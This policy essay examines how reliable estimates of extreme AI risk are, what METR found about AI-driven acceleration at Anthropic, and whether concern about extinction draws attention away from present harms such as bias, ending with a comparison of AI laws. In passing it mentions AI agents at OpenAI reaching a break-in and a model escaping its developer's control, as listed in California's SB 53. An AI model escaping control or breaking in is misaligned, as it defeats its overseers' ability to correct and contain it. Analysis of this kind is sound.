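A second piece of evidence from 2026 concerns how long governments have to prepare. Some METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clearly specified goals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

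Suppose a regulator needs four years to hire experts and set up a testing programme. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice the earlier rate, they would make what used to be eight years' worth of progress in that time. At 1.3 times the earlier rate, they would make about five years' worth, and at 3 times, twelve. Rules based on today's models would also go out of date sooner.

The estimate should be treated with caution because it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and because progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that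 it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The same investigation shows how hard it can be to tell when a conditional commitment applies. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If crossing a threshold triggers costly restrictions, the developer should not be the only one to judge whether it has been crossed.

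When Dafoe wrote in 2018, the case for preparing early rested on much weaker evidence about timing. Dafoe cited experts who put the probability that AI would radically transform welfare, wealth or power at about 10 per cent within a decade and about 25 per cent within two. He explained in a footnote that these figures came from a survey about something more demanding, AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. He also warned that the forecasts were not especially reliable, because the respondents were not expert forecasters and nobody knew how accurate their stated probabilities were.

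Even taken at face value, those figures did not make waiting obviously wrong. In the option-value example, waiting is the better choice if the chance that harm strikes first is below 18 per cent. If the danger were real and would strike as soon as such AI arrived, the 2018 forecasts would have justified waiting for one decade but not for two. Eight years of the first decade have passed. The events of 2026 cannot show whether 10 per cent was the right figure, and they do not show that radically transformative AI will arrive by 2028. But a government that needs four years to prepare has less time to wait than it had in 2018. The agents at OpenAI took two months to go from a first note to a break-in.

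## How reliable are the estimates of extreme AI risk?

How long a government can wait before acting, and how much it should spend, depend on how likely the danger is. In Jones's baseline, an initial risk of 1 per cent justifies enormous spending, while a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies none. But nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there have been none, and experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

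An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that scientists can also estimate the risk from asteroids, even without a record of civilisation-ending impacts. They can use thousands of small impacts to work out how quickly frequency falls with size, and physics to work out how large an impact would have to be for dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable record or theory, so researchers ask people for their judgement. Some ask thousands of AI researchers the same question. Others run forecasting tournaments with prizes, or Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers.

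### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 214 completed every round.

The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 people rated some risks and as few as 34 rated others. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average probability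 of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI goals that conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system's own goals.

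The study gives a figure for each risk but did not include a question about the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the answers are consistent, that chance must be at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely single risk. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be 85 per cent. But the risks in the study are not independent, because one failure can lead to another and the categories overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

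The experts also considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed sectors. They placed most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. This pattern holds for discrimination as well as for weapons, so it supports regulating developers without showing that extreme risks should come first.

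The ranking is also of limited use for setting priorities. The study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. It did not define "pragmatic" either, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What counted as catastrophic

A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage of another kind, such as a global loss of privacy. Jones values a life at $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected AI to cost $100 billion and kill nobody could therefore give the same answer as one who expected it to kill a million people.

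The mismatch also affects the lower levels. "Severe" harm covered up to a million deaths but only up to $10 billion in losses, a thousandfold difference at the top of the range. A loss of $50 billion fell between the severe and catastrophic levels.

The scale describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", but the threshold is $100 billion, only about a third of one per cent of American GDP. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Five years at that rate would exceed the threshold, although AI causes only part of the total. The threshold in the Delphi study was originally $10 billion, but the researchers raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

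One expert in the study wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI models below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so an expert who added up many small losses could call discrimination catastrophic without expecting any single disaster. This may help explain why experts still gave even familiar harms at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The study is evidence that experts expect AI to do a lot of damage, but it does not show how much they expect to come from extreme events rather than moderate ones.

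### Forecasts of much larger catastrophes

Forecasting tournaments have used a far stricter threshold. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a catastrophe had to kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people, within five years. Karger, one of the organisers, explains this definition in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants forecast extinction separately. The 169 participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about world politics.

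Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent.

For catastrophe by 2030, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent is about 60 to 2,000 times higher. The two sets of estimates do not have to contradict each other, because their different thresholds could account for the whole gap. If the deaths from AI disasters followed a power law with a tail index of 0.6, close to the figure for wars, a disaster 800 times as deadly would be about 55 times rarer. With an index of 1.1, it would be about 1,600 times rarer. This is only a rough check, because the 21.5 per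 cent also includes financial and political harms.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, this time under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

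| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who uses these forecasts has to decide how likely each scenario is. If these two were the only possible scenarios and were equally likely, the risk by 2100 would be about 6 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. If it happens by 2050, both experts and superforecasters see a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. For the experts, multiplying the two figures gives about 16 per cent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, with a threshold of a million deaths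 instead of 50. The Delphi experts therefore appear considerably more worried, although their scale also covered harms other than deaths and money.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers. In the Delphi study, only 20 per cent of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Experts also rated the risks in their own fields, which they may see as especially serious. But a separate question let all the experts choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and centralisation of power second, so the specialists' ratings alone don't explain why those two ranked high.

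A self-selected audience can give very different estimates of extreme AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave an average of 16.2 per cent on nearly the same question. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the Harvard survey also used slightly different wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and took place after more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

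The choice of average also affects the estimates. The researchers' median answer was 5 per cent, less than a third of their mean, because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The Delphi study reports means and the tournaments report medians, so some of the gap between their estimates may come from using different averages.

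The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. One version set no deadline, so two people who agreed about this century could answer differently if only one of them was thinking about the next. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

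Even careful surveys can include questions whose answers are not probabilities. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* points out that one question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who expected 30 per cent of the panel to choose the slow scenario should have answered "30 per cent", however likely they thought that scenario was.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the human researchers'. This agreement adds little evidence because the models' answers are not independent of earlier estimates. The models were trained on human writing, which includes the published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters.

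Disagreement also persists after long discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied interviews from a popular technology podcast to find the source of such differences. They used language models to break each argument into its premises, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagree about current facts or about whether extinction would be bad. They disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover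 from its failures. Evidence can bear on both questions, so the range of estimates may narrow as AI develops, whereas a moral disagreement would be harder to resolve with evidence.

### What a track record can show

Governments could give some forecasters' estimates more weight if those forecasters had been right more often than others. By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

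Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI ability, and the experts had given 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by Steinhardt. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

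This is a weak reason to think the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were too low, since LEAP's experts consider catastrophe about five times as likely if progress is rapid. But forecasters who misjudge how fast AI improves can still be right that people will keep it under control. The superforecasters were also too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

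Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The most accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate, so a government cannot yet use forecasters' past accuracy to decide whose estimates to trust.

A much longer record might not help either, because someone with a good record on elections can still make huge errors about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly. The other does too, except that they never give a figure below 1 per cent, so they report a one in a million risk as 10,000 times larger than it is. It would take about 100 million predictions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better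 using one common method of scoring forecasts, and about a trillion using another.

### Should governments use these estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of existential risk from AI should not guide policy. They argue that the estimates are guesses, however precise they look, because they rest on neither past cases nor a tested theory. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the forecasting community overlaps with groups that were already worried about existential risk.

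Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about political legitimacy. They say a government that stops a company from releasing an AI model owes the company and the public a justification that reasonable people could accept, and they do not think a forecaster's intuition can provide one. They want governments to choose policies that would help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one.

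A government that ignores the estimates still has to act on some view of the probability. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make the danger worse. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

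Doubt about who is right does not justify acting on the lowest figure. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the risk at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right should act on the average, about 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nothing supports giving the groups equal weight. A geometric average, which gives less influence to the higher figure, would be about 1.5 per cent.

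Some decisions are the same whichever estimate of the risk is right. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it lowers a decade's risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.05 per cent a decade. To pay for itself, the work would have to remove about 3 per cent of that risk, or 0.4 per cent of the risk estimated by the median AI expert. A government could therefore reasonably fund the work without deciding which group to believe. A decision to halt AI development would depend on which estimate was right, because the cost would be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, like the others to acting early, is therefore much stronger against coercive restrictions than against research.

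People's reactions can also change the risk. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so they thought that outcome unlikely. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason not to pass such laws, it would remove the safeguard the estimates depended on. The Delphi study partly avoids this problem by asking about two scenarios, but it would be more useful to ask how much a particular policy would change the risk.

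### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God probably does not exist, because the possible reward is infinite. By the same reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, preventing it is everyone's first priority, however unlikely extinction is.

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows the difficulty without using infinity. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a huge number of lives in return. You put the chance that the stranger will do this at one in a quadrillion. The stranger then promises to save a quintillion lives, a thousand times a quadrillion, so handing over the wallet would save 1,000 lives in expectation. If you become more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number.

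Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a benefit, however tiny, is better than a certain smaller benefit if the uncertain benefit is large enough. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives in expectation. A fanatic would choose it over a project that was certain to save 9,000 people now, which seems absurd to many people.

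But it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or 10,000 people with a probability of 99 per cent. The second option looks better. So does cutting the probability by another hundredth of its value to save ten times as many people again. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was a mistake, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

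One alternative is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. But a city that faces 1,000 independent dangers, each with a chance of one in two million, would then ignore a total risk of about one in 2,000. Another alternative is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, as Nordhaus did in reply to the dismal theorem. Near the cap, however, saving another billion people would add almost no value.

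None of this is a reason to dismiss a risk of several per cent. Governments and companies routinely prepare for much less likely events, as the rules for European insurers and Dutch chemical plants show. The argument for putting extreme risks first also doesn't depend on counting vast numbers of future people. A 1 per cent chance of 800 million deaths, mostly of people alive today, amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

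The problem of tiny probabilities can return when we ask what one action would achieve. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 per cent and a $10 million research project would remove one part in 100,000 of it. The project then has a one in two million chance of preventing extinction. This sounds like Pascal's mugging, but in expectation the project would save 4,000 people alive today, at $2,500 each. Many such projects together could also remove a noticeable share of the risk, just as a programme of inspections prevents many air crashes although any single inspection rarely prevents one. The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody has measured how much of the risk such a project would remove.

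The charge of fanaticism is fair against someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost impossible but still puts it first because trillions of people might live later. It does not fit someone who accepts the median expert's forecast. It is hard for a critic to make this charge and also claim that the forecasts are worthless, because the charge depends on knowing that the probability is tiny.

### Are extreme AI risks still improbable?

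The common description of extreme AI risks as "low-probability, high-impact" is accurate only for some harms, deadlines and rates of AI progress. It fits an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, to which the median LEAP expert gives a chance of 1 per cent or less in both scenarios. But the same panel gives 10 per cent for this century if progress is rapid, which is too high to call low-probability. METR's findings at Anthropic make that scenario harder to dismiss. Spread evenly, 10 per cent by 2100 is about one chance in 700 each year. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 is likelier in any given year, at about one in 100, but would kill far fewer people.

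In 2018, Dafoe cautioned that extreme dangers might not be highly probable. This still applies to extinction, for which estimates range from almost zero to well above 10 per cent. But the case for studying extreme risks no longer has to depend on remote possibilities. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, and the rest to nuclear war, natural pandemics and all other causes.

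## Has the focus on extreme risks taken attention, money and law away from moderate harms?

Even if extreme AI risks are as likely as the median expert thinks, work on them may leave less help for people AI is already harming. Critics began making this argument in 2023, after hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* examines this demand. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and surveillance, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing in AI companies.

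Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues later made a fuller argument, based on scarcity, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can consider only so many dangers, and people tend to copy one another in choosing what to worry about. They object only to ranking extinction by a superintelligent AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and do not want research on existential risk to stop.

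*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks. This recommendation depends on a forecast that AI able to threaten humanity is far off, partly because AI agents were nowhere near as good at AI research as an ordinary human technician. METR's findings at Anthropic have made that claim out of date. The commentary also accepts that safety measures will become necessary as general AI gets closer, so its reasoning now supports more work on extreme risks than it did in 2025.

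AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes a broader charge in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. It accepts that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argues that no present harm can compete once someone multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. This is a strong objection to anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. The objection is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley, whose package passes a cost-benefit test even when it counts only the benefits to living Americans.

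These critics think the focus on extreme risks might make the public worry less about present harms, draw funders and researchers away from them, lead politicians to neglect them, or let companies use talk of extinction to escape regulation. Any one of these effects could happen without the others.

### What the distraction argument assumes

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts:

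1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

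They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. The table shows their answers to the first two questions.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
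| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners are prominent too | Unlikely. Executives already had power and money |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Limited evidence |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Doubtful. They have also acted on deepfakes, bias and fraud | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 |

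They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers. Extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. But they acknowledge some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination might spend a safety budget on removing biased material from training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider useless.

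One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Some of the paper's evidence is also thin. Google's chief executive called the company's biased image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, but one company's response to a scandal doesn't show what companies usually choose to discuss. The paper also compares AI executives with tobacco and energy executives, who had great influence over policy too. But tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products, while several AI executives have signed a warning about extinction, which ordinary lobbying does not fully explain.

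The critics' premises are therefore mostly unproven rather than false. They are hard to test because we would have to know how much attention moderate harms would have got without the focus on extreme risks. If newspapers print 20 per cent more articles about algorithmic discrimination this year, but would have printed 50 per cent more had extinction not been in the news, then the focus on extinction has reduced coverage of discrimination even though that coverage grew.

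### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

An experiment avoids this problem by showing warnings to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024, with no participant in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

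Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

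Headlines warning of existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on people's views of present harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

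| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a drop of about 5 per cent of the scale's range that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, but half the participants in the second were British and none in the third were, so the effect may differ between countries. Overall, the results give no consistent evidence of distraction, a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.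 In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

People were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential catastrophes, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. These equal ratings are odd if people took the existential outcomes literally, but they fit the evidence that people struggle to feel the difference between a large number of deaths and an enormous one.

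The experiments cannot show what funders or legislators do. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislator who spends a month on a bill about biological weapons cannot spend that month on hiring discrimination. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas a Senate adviser may hear the same warnings every week for years. And a small group of officials and donors can change priorities even if public opinion stays the same.

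### Where the money and the researchers went

Most of the direct evidence on attention and funding comes from 2023, when public interest in extinction risk increased sharply. Google searches for algorithmic bias rose afterwards. In a statistical analysis of searches since January 2022, interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and fewer for copyright, but had no clear relationship with searches for most other topics. Several well-known AI ethics researchers also gained Twitter followers faster than before. This evidence is weak because the launch of new chatbots could have raised interest in all AI topics.

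Foundations also kept funding AI ethics. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $110,000 to $440,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on current harms. But foundations can take a year or more to change direction, so these decisions do not rule out a later shift away from ethics.

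Money for extreme risks has grown far more since then. Loi and colleagues complain that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety, a figure from a 2023 post. The same funder committed more than that in August 2026 alone. The imbalance they describe has probably widened, at least among philanthropists.

An imbalance in funding does not show that one cause took money from the other. Coefficient Giving also pays for work on global health, so if it stopped funding AI safety, the money might go to malaria prevention rather than audits of hiring software. The Ford Foundation could keep funding AI ethics no matter how much other donors spent on biosecurity. The charge would be much stronger against a funder that had cut grants for work on discrimination to pay for work on extinction.

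Competition for skilled people is more plausible. Coefficient Giving considers staff time a tighter limit on its work than money, and an engineer who can test a model for help with weapons can often test it for bias too, so time spent on one test is unavailable for the other. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on scenarios they consider speculative. They accepted that hiring people to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers was justified, so their complaint is mainly about research on misaligned AI. One month's job advertisements cannot show how many people already work on each subject, or what the companies would otherwise have hired them to do.

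### Did politicians lose interest in present harms?

Extreme risks dominated one important meeting, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with harms such as bias. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others.

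Politicians were acting on moderate harms at the same time. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. In 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, SB 53. This did not stop the legislature from passing other AI laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws from that year.

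The clearest loss of attention is in expert advice. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* left bias, privacy and copyright to other bodies, so governments that rely on the report now have to look elsewhere for advice on those subjects.

Loi and colleagues also describe how funders gain access to politicians. In 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The example shows that people worried about extreme risks had a route into the Senate. To show that this drew attention away from moderate harms, we would also need to know what Heinrich would have done without the adviser.

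### How much harm the law calls catastrophic

The law treats extreme and moderate risks in a mixed way, partly because legislators use "catastrophic" for much smaller events than most researchers do. If extreme risks had crowded moderate ones out of the law, we would expect a clearer pattern of strict rules on extreme risks and few on moderate ones.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists the qualifying incidents: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to the California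 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The safety framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025 covered far larger harms of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

SB 53 protects people against some moderate harms as well as extreme ones, because it covers incidents that kill more than 50 people. An airliner crash can kill that many, and a country recovers from it. But the law leaves out the moderate harms that AI ethics researchers study most. If a biased screening tool cost two million job applicants $1,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the law's $1 billion threshold. It still would not count, because the loss would be income spread over millions of separate decisions, not property damage from a single incident.

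New York's RAISE Act also deals with advanced models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the Californian law with the New York bill before its final amendments. That version required a harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which is a narrower test than California's because a disaster can be foreseeable without being probable.

Most laws on moderate harms set no threshold for deaths or damage. They apply to particular uses of AI, and one unfair decision about one person can be enough. The European Union calls many of these uses "high-risk", although they are far from extreme. Examples include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The table compares the main laws and their dates.

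| Law | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | January 2026 |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | AI in employment | January 2026 |
| EU ban on certain image generators | Sexual images of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety of the most advanced models | 1 January 2027 |
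| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Automated tools that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance and health care | 1 January 2027. The law it replaced was due in February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Tools that replace human judgement in many of the same decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

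There are at least as many laws on moderate harms as on extreme risks, and some are already in force. But both postponements in the table concern discrimination, and they are the best recent evidence for the critics' case.

### Why Europe postponed its rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and member states were late in designating the national authorities that would check compliance. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated those authorities, according to Forkast. The European Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

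The delay's effects will last beyond the 16 months. In general, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, so companies now have longer to release systems under the old rules. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as machinery, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

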